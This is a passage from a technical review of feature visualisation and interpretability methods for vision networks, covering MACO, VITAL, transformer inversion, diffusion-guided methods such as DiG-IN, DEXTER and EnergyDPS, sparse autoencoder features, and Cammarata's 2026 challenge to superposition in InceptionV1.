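The fixed magnitudes may not be the main reason for these gains. When Fel and colleagues removed the random transformations on FlexiViT, MACO had a slightly better plausibility distance than the 2017 recipe (707 against 736) but a slightly worse FID (325 against 313). MACO did better on both scores only when each method used its own transformations. Those transformations also lowered MACO's class score from 11.7 to about 5, so the more natural pictures were less effective at the original aim of showing what activates the unit most.

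The researchers say that realism does not guarantee a good explanation, and that showing a misleading feature the network relies on may require an unnatural spectrum. They therefore also ran a user study with the covered-photograph task that Zimmermann and colleagues introduced. In a pilot, people scored 83% without any reference pictures because one square often covered only background, so the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

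The researchers recruited 191 people, excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, and analysed the answers of the remaining 174. Each person judged 19 classes on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Compared with seeing no pictures, seeing MACO pictures multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, or by 2.0 with the transparency map. The difference between the two versions was not significant. Pictures from the 2017 method gave no significant benefit. The transformer was the hardest network to predict.

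This is good evidence that MACO helps people more than the older recipe does. But all the units represented named classes such as "peacock" and "broccoli", so a participant who recognised the class could often work out which square mattered. The study does not show whether MACO helps with hidden units. It also does not show whether MACO helps more than photographs, because no participants saw photographs as references.

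### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

In *VITAL*, Ada Görgün, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer search for an image whose activations in several earlier layers resemble those of 50 reference photographs, rather than one that maximises an activation. To visualise a class, they use random training photographs of that class as references, and for a hidden unit they use the patches of photographs that activate it most.

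For each channel, the program sorts the synthesised image's activations from weakest to strongest, does the same for the photographs, and compares the two lists:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)} - \bar{z}'_{(i)}\big)^2.$$

Here $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th weakest activation in the image, and $\bar{z}'_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th weakest activation averaged over the photographs. The full loss sums the results over layers and adds small penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

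Sorting the activations discourages repeated objects without fixing their positions. Suppose an eye channel has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 9 at four positions in a typical photograph, and 9, 0, 8 and 9 in a synthesised image. After sorting, the pairs are 0 and 0, 0 and 8, 1 and 9, and 9 and 9, which gives a loss of 32. The search can lower the loss by removing two of the three eyes, and the remaining eye can be anywhere. This freedom can also disrupt local arrangement, as Görgün and colleagues found in some pictures, including one of a Persian cat.

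Photographs contain much that is irrelevant to a particular hidden unit, so when VITAL visualises one, it multiplies each activation by a *relevance* score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the chosen unit and divides its activation backwards among the earlier activations that contributed to it. For a unit that responds to ears, a background channel may be very active but have almost no relevance, so it has little effect on the match.

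The next table shows how often the class pictures were recognised by the network they came from and by a separate CLIP model. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy on photographs that the first network had classified correctly.

| Network | Own network: MACO | Own network: VITAL | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: VITAL | CLIP: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29% | 100% | 13% | 67% | 69% |
| DenseNet121 | 9% | 100% | 9% | 59% | 71% |
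| ConvNeXt-base | 66% | 100% | 7% | 64% | 66% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44% | 100% | 4% | 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 | 25% | 90% | 18% | 56% | 66% |

MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' finding that other classifiers recognised about 91% of its ResNetV2 pictures. The two teams used different image sizes and slightly different networks, and the scores evidently depend a good deal on the settings. Raising the resolution to 1,024 pixels cut MACO's score on ResNet50 to 2%. When Görgün and colleagues ran the 2017 parameterisation with MACO's settings, MACO did better than it on four of the five networks and worse on DenseNet121. Plug-In Inversion's pictures scored 100% on ViT-L-32, higher than VITAL's, but CLIP recognised only 38% of them.

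In the main user study, 58 people rated how well a picture matched a class name, rated how well a hidden unit's picture matched its reference photographs, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The second rating favours VITAL because its search was set up to match such photographs. The free descriptions are stronger evidence that people can recognise the content.

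Another 42 people did a version of the covered-photograph task. For nine hidden units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. Crowd workers had scored 68% in Zimmermann and colleagues' original experiment, so these trials were probably easier. The trials also covered few units and did not compare VITAL with photographs.

### Whether reference photographs bring back the correlations

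VITAL's class pictures largely lose the main advantage of synthesised images, which is that they can leave out things that merely accompany the cause of a response. If most photographs of a fish include water, the search favours images that reproduce the activations for water, whether or not the fish unit uses them.

The loss for these pictures depends on earlier layers and labelled photographs, not on the class unit, so swapping the output weights for "tench" and "goldfish" would leave both pictures unchanged. The pictures show what a class's photographs have in common in those layers rather than what the class unit responds to.

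Relevance scores make the loss depend on the chosen unit again. When Görgün and colleagues tried them on the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed mainly the cap and left out the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between making a picture understandable to people and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning, and they leave the scores out of their standard class pictures. VITAL does use the scores for hidden units, where they can filter out grass that happens to surround an animal. How well this works depends on the relevance method, which gives only an estimate.

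In one of their own experiments, adding 20 photographs from other classes to ResNet50's reference set reduced CLIP's recognition of the pictures from 67% to 47%, but ResNet50 still recognised 99.9% of them. The quality of the references therefore matters, but a user could not tell that they were poor by checking whether the network recognised its own picture. A more direct test would be to add an irrelevant object to every reference photograph and check whether it appeared in the picture.

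The path-similarity check could also help, but there are few results for these methods. Geirhos and colleagues ran it only on the 2017 recipe, which did poorly. The papers on adversarially trained networks and transformer visualisation predate the check, and neither the MACO nor the VITAL paper reports using it. MACO's better plausibility score is the nearest equivalent, though it does not compare same-class with different-class photographs. VITAL would probably do well on the check, but this would be weak evidence of faithfulness because its search already matches activations from class photographs.

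### Inverting transformers

Inversion avoids the problem of choosing a unit, and researchers have returned to it for transformers. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained a separate inverse network for every layer, which becomes expensive in large models. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained one small inverse for each stage of a network. Each learns to recover the previous stage's activations, and the program applies them one after another to get back to an image:

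$$\hat{x}_{j:0} = \big(\mathcal{N}_{1:0}^{-1} \circ \dots \circ \mathcal{N}_{j:j-1}^{-1}\big)(x_j).$$

For the Detection Transformer (DETR), which finds and labels objects in a scene, using small inverse modules instead of a full inverse network cut the number of trained weights from 358 million to 96 million. The reconstructions had larger pixel errors but sometimes showed more recognisable content. A classifier recognised 46% of reconstructions from the last stage of another transformer, Swin, compared with 17% for the older method. Rathjens and colleagues explain that a full inverse network tends to fill gaps with average grey, while the small modules have to fill them with plausible activations. This plausible content can come from the modules' training rather than from the features being inverted, which was also a concern with earlier generators.

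When objects in photographs were recoloured, for example by making a stop sign green, ViT's reconstructions kept the new colours. DETR's gradually lost them, and after its later stages the sign was red again. The red may have come from the inverse module, so the loss of green is safer evidence, and it suggests that DETR had discarded the colour. Recolouring whole photographs lowered ViT's accuracy but left DETR's performance unaffected, as the reconstructions had suggested.

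Reconstructions from DETR also changed people's poses, omitted objects that DETR had not detected, and added a suit to a man wearing a tie. The researchers attribute the suit to associations that DETR had learned, but an inverse module trained on photographs could have learned the same association. To find the source of the broader difference between the models, they trained DETR to classify images, and the reconstructions still showed generic objects. The reconstructions kept more detail when the researchers removed later parts of the convolutional network that precedes DETR's transformer. That network therefore seems to be a major cause of the difference, more than the task or the training data.

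Replacing a fifth of ViT's patch codes with noise damaged only the corresponding parts of the reconstruction, which supports Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that ViT's patches keep their positions. DETR's inverse filled those parts with plausible content. Rathjens and colleagues then switched off attention between ViT's image patches, so that only the class token could gather information from them. After further training, the model still classified about 69% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

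In 2026, Jensen inverted a much smaller code, the 384 numbers that the smallest version of DINOv3 produces for a whole image. The program searches for an image whose code points in the same direction as the target code. It crops and alters the image in ways that DINOv3 was trained to be insensitive to, so the model's training partly determines the choice of transformations. A total-variation penalty and an untrained transformer that generates the pixels add further priors.

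The program produced mountains, snow and a lake from the code of an alpine photograph, but arranged them differently. Jensen ran it four times for each of three photographs, and the results varied, as expected when so few numbers describe an image. Features shared by the results could still come from the priors, as with Mahendran and Vedaldi's repeated runs.

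## 2023–2026: diffusion models as image priors

From 2023, several groups replaced the generators of 2016 with diffusion models, the type of network behind text-to-image programs such as Stable Diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to photographs, from a faint grain to enough to hide the picture completely, and the network learns to predict the added noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats until a clean image remains. A text prompt can guide every step. In Stable Diffusion, CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into a code, which the denoising network uses along with the noisy image.

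Plug and Play had already used a denoiser as a prior, because the difference between a noisy input and its cleaned version points towards more probable images. A diffusion model supplies such a direction at every level of noise. A search through a generator can find only images that the generator can draw, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged of DGN-AM. Stable Diffusion was trained on a large, varied collection of captioned images, so it can draw many more things than a generator trained on ImageNet.

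### Optimising the generation process

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a denoising procedure that adds no noise after the start. The starting noise and the text codes then fully determine the image, so a program can trace the gradient from a classifier back through every denoising step. The method uses this gradient to adjust the starting noise and a separate text code for each step. The resulting codes need not match any sentence, which helps when nobody knows how to describe what the search should find.

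One use is to find images on which two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, disagree about a class $y$. The search maximises

$$p_f\big(y \mid G(z, C)\big) - p_g\big(y \mid G(z, C)\big),$$

where $G$ is the whole generation process, $z$ the starting noise and $C$ the text codes. It begins with an ordinary picture of the class.

When $f$ was an adversarially trained vision transformer and $g$ an ordinary one, the objects kept their shape but lost their texture and came to look like smooth cartoons. For one koala, the ordinary network's confidence fell from 96% to 0%, while the adversarially trained network's rose from 79% to 86%. This agrees with earlier findings that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape.

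Augustin and colleagues then compared CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. CLIP classifies images without extra training by choosing the class name whose text code best matches the image. The search found several mistakes that seem to come from the wording of the names. CLIP labelled waffles as a "waffle iron", a stone bridge as a "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon". It labelled a picture of outer space with the words "space bar" on it as the keyboard key.

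Stable Diffusion also relies on a CLIP text encoder and may share some of these confusions, so the generated images alone leave some doubt about where the confusions come from. The researchers therefore looked up real photographs of waffles, arch bridges and other subjects, since an image prior can't cause errors on these. For seven of the eight photographs they show, CLIP gave the wrong class at least 81% confidence. It also labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

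For single neurons in a classifier's last hidden layer, a vision-language model first lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the neuron most. The search then starts from the object whose generated pictures activate the neuron most strongly. For four neurons, the optimised pictures showed four different kinds of water, and each neuron responded strongly only to its own kind. For one of these neurons, two training photographs had activations of 7.2 and 8.0, plain pictures of "water" had 0.02 and 2.1, and the optimised pictures had 16.4 and 17.6. A picture can therefore look like an ordinary photograph and still activate a neuron about twice as strongly as the training photographs that activate it most.

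*DiG-IN* can also edit a real photograph. The program finds noise and codes that reproduce the photograph, then raises or lowers one neuron's activation while penalising changes to the main object. One neuron, which earlier researchers had labelled as a misleading cue for "fiddler crab", turned out to respond to sand. In one photograph, lowering its activation removed the sand and cut the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" from 93% to 4%. Removing dry grass from around a prairie chicken cut the confidence from 87% to 1%. The effect was smaller for a neuron linked to "gondola", where confidence stayed at 87% or more in five of six edited pictures.

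In another test, the program edited a photograph of a grey whale to maximise a combination of neurons that earlier work had linked to jets of water. The classifier's confidence in "fireboat" rose from 0% to 97%. These edits show that the classifier relies on the background, but not that it does so only through the chosen neurons, because removing sand also changes the activations of many others.

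### Searching for a prompt

*DiG-IN* fits its codes to a single image, whereas Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, look for one prompt that works with any starting noise. They learn a *soft prompt*, a list of numbers that replaces a word's code, and draw fresh noise at every step of the search so that the prompt doesn't come to suit only one noise sample. A user can put ordinary words before the soft prompt, such as "the shape of", to look for shapes that activate a unit.

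DiffExplainer also tries to detect misleading cues automatically. For each of a class's five most important features, it generates ten images that activate both the class and the feature. A segmentation program then measures how much of each image the named object fills, and DiffExplainer labels the feature spurious if the average is too low. For the class "padlock", the images showed a pattern of wood and no padlock. The classifier can therefore score "padlock" highly when no padlock is present, although this does not show how often wood misleads it in practice.

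*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for actual words. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …". Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, the classifier scores the image, and the gradient passes back through both models to a learned code that influences which words BERT picks. This gradient proved too weak on its own, so the program also pushes BERT towards the words that have worked best so far. This addition raised the share of images from the final sentences that were classified as intended from 12% to 75%.

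DEXTER then makes 50 images for a class. One copy of GPT-4o mini captions them, and another reads the captions and writes a report on what the classifier relies on and whether it is biased.

The Waterbirds dataset gives a fairly direct test of DEXTER's words because it has a built-in shortcut, with most land birds shown on land and most water birds near water. The words for the land-bird class were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and those for the water-bird class were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", none of which names a bird. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to find the photographs that break the pattern, and retrained the classifier to do well on those too. Its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 92.4% for the best of the other methods, which used the training data to find the groups.

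The written reports are less convincing. The researchers trained a classifier to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data with too many men in the younger group. The report on the younger class mentioned a "slight focus" on men, but only after skin tone and idealised facial features, which the researchers had not planted. A hundred people rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but the researchers had told these raters whether the classifier had a gender bias, so the ratings don't show whether the reports would have led anyone to discover the bias.

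### Departing as little as possible from natural images

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes EnergyDPS, which uses no prompt. It treats an explanation as a whole distribution of images, not one best image. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen target, it picks the one that departs least from natural images. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a natural image and $s(x)$ the feature's activation, the answer is

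$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where a higher target requires a larger $\beta$.

Suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. If $e^\beta = 10$, each extra unit of activation multiplies an image's weight by ten. The three groups then have total weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which normalise to about 32%, 32% and 36%, and the average activation rises from 0.11 to 1.04. Of all distributions with this average, this one departs least from the original. Activation maximisation would show only images with an activation of 2, and a collection of top photographs would leave out those with an activation of 0.

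The gradient of $\log q_\beta$ has one part for realism and one for the activation, as in Plug and Play. EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model as the denoiser and visualises features like those of a sparse autoencoder, whereas Plug and Play visualised classes and single neurons.

The argument against prompts follows from the same principle. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution departs from another. Let $q$ be a distribution that some prompt can produce and that reaches the target activation. Then

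$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta).$$

The last term measures what is lost by going through a prompt, and it is zero only if the prompt produces $q_\beta$ exactly. For a feature that responds to a particular curve or texture, there may be no prompt that comes close. The inequality does not give the size of this loss, so it has to be measured experimentally.

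To draw an image, EnergyDPS starts from pure noise. At each step

1. the diffusion model estimates what the finished image will look like;
2. the vision model computes the feature's activation on this estimate, and the gradient shows how to change the noisy image to raise it;
3. the program takes an ordinary denoising step;
4. it moves the result a little along the gradient, by an amount that depends on $\beta$.

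EnergyDPS needs no training for a new feature, but it only approximates the formula. Exact sampling would require knowing how the feature changes the probability of every half-noisy image, which is usually impossible to calculate, so it uses an estimate of the finished image instead. It also switches off the gradient when the activation passes a cap.

Because the user chooses the target, the method can also show what a feature responds to at lower activations. For one feature, images with a low activation showed green courts with painted lines, while a tennis ball appeared at the highest activations. An ordinary visualisation would probably have shown only the ball.

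### What the scores measure

Carnemolla and colleagues compare DEXTER with earlier methods using two scores. The first uses CLIP to measure whether an image is closer to the text "Good photo" or "Bad photo". The second adds the class name to both texts.

| Method | "Good photo" | "Good photo of a [class]" |
|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| DGN-AM | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | 0.82 | 0.72 |
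| DiffExplainer | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DEXTER | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Neither score uses the network that the pictures are supposed to explain. Swapping two neurons' pictures would not change the first score, and any decent photograph would do well on it. The second can penalise a faithful picture. The images for the five most important features of "dog sled" contained no sled, so they are poor matches for "photo of a dog sled", even though the missing sled is what a user should learn about that classifier. The scores may not track realism well either, since Mahendran and Vedaldi's fragmented images beat those of DGN-AM.

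Two other tests by Carnemolla and colleagues do involve the classifier, an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In the first, they used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images from each prompt for 30 classes and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. It did so for 75% of images prompted with DEXTER's words, 65% with the class name alone, and 60% with a description by ChatGPT. Most of DEXTER's advantage over the class name came from the 15 classes known to depend on misleading cues, where it scored 63% against 43%. On the other 15, the scores were 88% and 86%. DiffExplainer scored 40%, but this was not a fair test because the researchers had replaced its soft prompts with captions.

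The second test added the most important visual cue from each written report to the class name. The success rate rose from 65% to 81% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 7 to 25 points). Twenty classes improved, seven were already at 100%, and three got worse. The clearest failure was "rifle", where adding "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the rate by 17 points.

This is the best evidence that the reports describe the classifier, but it is not conclusive. The name "space bar" is ambiguous, so its rise from 6% to 57% may simply reflect the cue helping Stable Diffusion draw the right object. Adding the cues to real photographs, or adding equally plausible cues absent from the reports, would distinguish between the two explanations.

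The main EnergyDPS experiment used 100 features that a relative of the sparse autoencoder had learned from a middle layer of DINOv3. The researchers tuned every method so that its images activated the features about as strongly as the top four photographs did. Four people then viewed the images four at a time, without knowing which method was used, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set shared a concept.

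| Method | Activation | Image quality (QualiCLIP) | Image quality (NRQM) | Clarity, four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

All four people preferred EnergyDPS, though one scored it only slightly above MACO (2.90 to 2.77). The last column averages all four people's scores, while the paper's own averages (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92) match the averages for the first three people.

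DiffExplainer reached nearly the same activation as the others, so its soft prompts can activate hidden features, but its images are less clear. DEXTER, which uses actual words, did worse. For a feature that seems to respond to wings, it reached only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This result covers only one feature, but it fits the argument about prompts. The comparison did not include *DiG-IN*, which also adjusts the starting noise and so does not depend on the prompt alone.

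The clarity ratings show whether people see a common theme in the images, but not whether the feature responds to that theme. If a feature responds to branches and all four images show birds on branches, viewers could confidently answer "birds" and give a high score. The raters did not have to predict how the feature would respond to a new photograph, as participants in the Tübingen experiments did, and nobody rated the top photographs for comparison. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside a diffusion model, judges its results by eye because the field has no accepted measure of interpretability.

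### How much the prior still decides

With EnergyDPS, the network being visualised clearly changes the images a great deal from what the diffusion prior produces alone. A test on one feature compared sets of 2,000 images using a standard distance between image collections. Two sets generated without guidance from the feature differed by 0.3. Guided sets differed from the unguided images by 30 at an average activation of 6, and by 65 at an average activation of 16. These distances do not show which details the network is responsible for.

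Another of their experiments suggests that, even among images with similar activations, the prior can still determine much of the content. They added a second objective, matching a text description of a great white shark, and kept the feature's activation between 16 and 18. As they strengthened the second objective, the images showed quite different things. The researchers use this to argue against mixing class scores into the search. But the second objective enters the formula in the same way as $\log p$, so adding it amounts to changing the prior.

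As a check, the researchers kept the feature the same and replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 faces. One image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and the other hardly changed, but they did not report whether viewers would name the same concept from both sets of images. Wang and Ponce came closer to answering that question when they compared two generators on the same brain cell.

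Checks on real photographs, like those of CLIP's errors, avoid the problem because they use no generator. But they can only confirm what the search has already found, and Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that the search could miss a weakness involving something Stable Diffusion cannot draw. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that a natural-image prior may leave out unnatural patterns that matter to the model. If a classifier relied on a faint high-frequency pattern, any of these methods could produce clean, plausible pictures that omit it.

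## 2020–2026: neurons, directions or learned features, and the case of language models

A better image prior doesn't help much when a unit responds to several unrelated things, because even an accurate picture of that unit explains little. In 2017 Olah and his co-authors did not know how to find directions that would make better targets than individual neurons. They later reported polysemantic neurons, such as InceptionV1's 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, and these reports persuaded much of the field to look for alternatives to single neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped write the reports, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the neurons.

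### Splitting units into simpler features

One way to find directions is to collect a layer's activations for many photographs and group the similar ones. David Klindt and colleagues did this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). They scored each direction with an automatic measure of interpretability, which they had checked against a large set of human judgements. They found directions that made more intuitive sense than single neurons. But photographs with similar activations tend to look alike, so a cluster can seem meaningful even if no later layer uses it.

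*PURE* (2024) instead splits a unit according to what made it respond. For each photograph that strongly activates the unit, it estimates how much each unit in an earlier layer contributed. It then groups photographs with similar contributions, and each group becomes a "pure" feature with its own circuit. On ResNets trained on ImageNet, this separated the groups better than methods based on activations alone, as measured with CLIP. But it could also split a unit that has only one meaning. For example, InceptionV1's dog-head units combine a pathway for left-facing heads with one for right-facing heads, so sorting by pathway might produce two features.

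Most researchers chose sparse autoencoders. If $h$ is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder computes a longer list of features $z$ and uses it to rebuild $h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. A common training objective is to minimise

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k,$$

where the second term keeps most features at zero for any given input. Each feature therefore has two directions. Its row of $W_e$ determines what activates it, and its column of $W_d$ is what it adds to the reconstruction.

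In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the orientations covered by the known curve neurons, and also separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. Curves are a good test because researchers already know what a curve detector should do. But orientation is continuous, so a longer list of features will divide it more finely whether or not the network represents the extra orientations separately.

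### Maximising a learned feature

Activation maximisation on a learned feature takes one extra step: passing the layer's activations through the encoder. The program computes the feature's value $z_k$ from the image and backpropagates the gradient to the image, keeping the weights of the network and the encoder fixed. If the feature is zero on the starting image, ReLU blocks the gradient, so the program must start from an image that activates the feature or maximise the feature's value before ReLU.

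A feature that responds to only one kind of object in photographs can still give a misleading visualisation. In the earlier example of superposition, neuron $a$ responds to one breed of dog, neuron $b$ to another, and both respond to cars. A learned car feature could compute $a + b - 1$. A car that gives activations of $(1, 1)$ scores 1, and a dog that gives $(1, 0)$ scores 0. But an exaggerated dog that gives $(3, 0)$ scores 2, more than the car. Even if no photograph produces such activations, a search for the image that maximises the feature is likely to reach them.

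*Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, by Adam Szokalski and Mateusz Modrzejewski, applies the method to a network that generates images. They call it *latent visualisation by optimisation*. Their target is a layer inside Stable Diffusion, where a feature can play different roles at different stages of denoising. For each feature, the program

1. runs the model on its training images and picks up to three denoising stages at which the feature is most often among the strongest;
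2. generates a starting image by *steering*, which means adding the feature's column of $W_d$ to the layer while the model draws a picture;
3. converts this image to the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion works;
4. adjusts the compressed image for 100 steps to raise the feature's activation at the chosen stage;
5. decodes the result into an ordinary image.

Searching the compressed image is about ten times faster than searching pixels, and it avoids the checkerboard gradients from the decoder. But it needs new penalties, because the decoder produces oversaturated images when the compressed values leave their usual range of about −3 to 3. At step 4, the program can add the amount of noise the network was trained to handle at that stage. This helped some features and harmed others, so the researchers tried both with and without noise and kept the better result.

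Feature 9984 was the clearest success. Its pictures showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, from every starting image and at every stage. The dataset examples shared no object or texture, and a viewer could easily have missed that their compositions followed the same diagonal. The steered images did not show the diagonal, so the search must have added it.

The search often failed on the layer's raw channels. Pictures for channel 1214 showed butterfly shapes at one stage and noise at the other two. Pictures for channel 25 mixed eyes, noses, paws and fur, and its dataset examples showed dogs, cats and bears. Szokalski and Modrzejewski call this channel polysemantic, but a channel that responds to animals in general might produce the same kinds of pictures and dataset examples.

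The learned features seem to have given clearer pictures than the channels, but the evidence is selective. The researchers tuned the method on 30 features and 30 channels, using different penalties and steering strengths for each group, and judged the results by eye. They did not count how often either succeeded. Without the steered starting image, every target they tested produced noise. The picture for feature 9984 also raised its activation to 10.6, well above its usual maximum of 3 to 4.

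The choice of regulariser could change what a feature seemed to represent. The image for feature 14 first looked like a muddy crowd, but under stronger random transformations it looked like cables. The researchers preferred the cable image because it matched the dataset examples. That is sensible, but once the match has been used to choose the image, it is no longer independent evidence that the image is right.

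### Changing a feature and redrawing the image

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, start from a photograph and change one feature. Fine distinctions are a problem for dataset examples, because two features can be active on the same birds, and even the same feathers, while one responds to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. For an image patch with activations $h$, where feature $k$ has the value $z_k$ and the column $w_k$ of $W_d$, the program computes

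$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, $\gamma = 1$ leaves it unchanged, and values above 1 strengthen it. The program edits only the patches where the feature is most active. A separate decoder, trained to reconstruct images from patch activations, then converts the edited activations into an image.

This tests something different from activation maximisation, which shows what makes the feature respond. In the dogs-and-cars example, a feature for the first breed could compute $a - b$, so that it ignores cars, but add only to $a$ when it is used to rebuild the layer. A search for the image that most activates the feature would try to lower $b$, while an edit would not change $b$.

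For one feature, the dataset examples showed birds with pale tails, so it was unclear whether the feature responded to the colour, the pose or flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail bright white. To test such explanations more widely, Gu and colleagues gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, various kinds of evidence about 1,000 features and asked it which of two new photographs activated each feature more. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, for DINOv3 features; guessing would give 50%. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs.

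| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same, plus redrawn images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding redrawn images to both kinds of photograph improved accuracy in seven of eight settings (four of the eight used a second vision model), but by less than two points each time. Adding weakly activating photographs helped more in every setting. Redrawing therefore seems most useful for cases that photographs leave ambiguous.

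The decoder also limits how far a viewer can trust the redrawn images. In tests, changing a patch feature moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for features of the class token, which describe the whole image. The decoder cannot draw an image from the class token, so for these features the program changes a combination of the patch features that most affect the target.

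### Whether InceptionV1 was ever tangled

In an essay he calls a "working hypothesis", Cammarata mainly argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed easy to interpret, which he attributes to faults in the architecture, made worse by weak visualisation tools. He trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of their last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

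He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a lack of space causes superposition, smaller networks should pack more unrelated features into each neuron. He found that their neurons covered broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has several for particular kinds of car.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an account of the essay by the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes a more extreme test. Cammarata cut the layer that contains the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten remained interpretable. One, for example, responded to curves and rings, merging what had been separate detectors for different angles.

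These experiments make it less likely that networks mix features arbitrarily whenever they run short of capacity. They are less decisive about the original network, because a modified InceptionV1 may be readable because the changes altered what its neurons learned, and that would not make the original neurons any less mixed. Cammarata replies that he also retrained the original architecture and followed its least readable neurons as they developed, and that they took on related features rather than random ones. The ten-neuron test also used an early layer, where simple shapes such as curves are common. The argument for superposition applies best to features that rarely occur together, so a late layer with many rare objects would have been a harder test.

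Zimmermann and colleagues found that people predicted the responses of units in ConvNeXt-B, a modern network, slightly less well than those of units in the original InceptionV1. Leiphone reports that Cammarata found over 99% of last-layer neurons readable in modern architectures such as ConvNeXt. Both results can be true if a neuron is easy to describe but its response to a new photograph is hard to predict. Zimmermann's crowd workers also judged units from the whole network, not only the last layer, and did not have Cammarata's newer tools.

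### The cat, the car and the dogs

Cammarata now proposes that neuron 4e:55 responds to a single feature, a V shape. According to Leiphone, fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat also raise its activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. Olah and colleagues had rejected a shared shape because the synthesised images contained details such as whiskers. Cammarata argues that these details appeared because the search exploited its objective. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so a search for a strong activation tends to drift towards images of animals and add details other than the feature the neuron detects. He therefore constrained the search to raise the activation through the same intermediate activations as real photographs do, and examined what inhibits the neuron as well as what excites it.

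The flames and fireboats are good evidence for a shape detector, because a neuron for cats and cars has no obvious reason to respond to them. But a shape detector alone doesn't explain the whiskers. The 2017 recipe had no generator that could supply them, so they probably appeared because they raised the activation or accompanied something else that did. The neuron might respond to V shapes in general, but more strongly to those that look like a cat. Simple drawings could test this, as they did for the curve detectors. If a plain V on a blank background activated the neuron nearly as much as a cat's face does, the case for a shape detector would be much stronger.

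The second example was the circuit that seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons for later use. Cammarata says that no later neuron in InceptionV1 recovers the car from that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

Leiphone reports that he traced gradients through the circuit and switched parts of it off. He concluded that the "dog" neurons detect any symmetrical object facing the camera. Searches for what activates them had produced dogs because the training data contain so many forward-facing dogs. The signal for a forward-facing car then continues to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

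This is a stronger argument than the one about cats, because it depends less on how synthesised images look. Storing a feature where nothing can retrieve it would be useless. But it is hard to show that no later neuron retrieves it, since the retrieval could itself be spread over many neurons.

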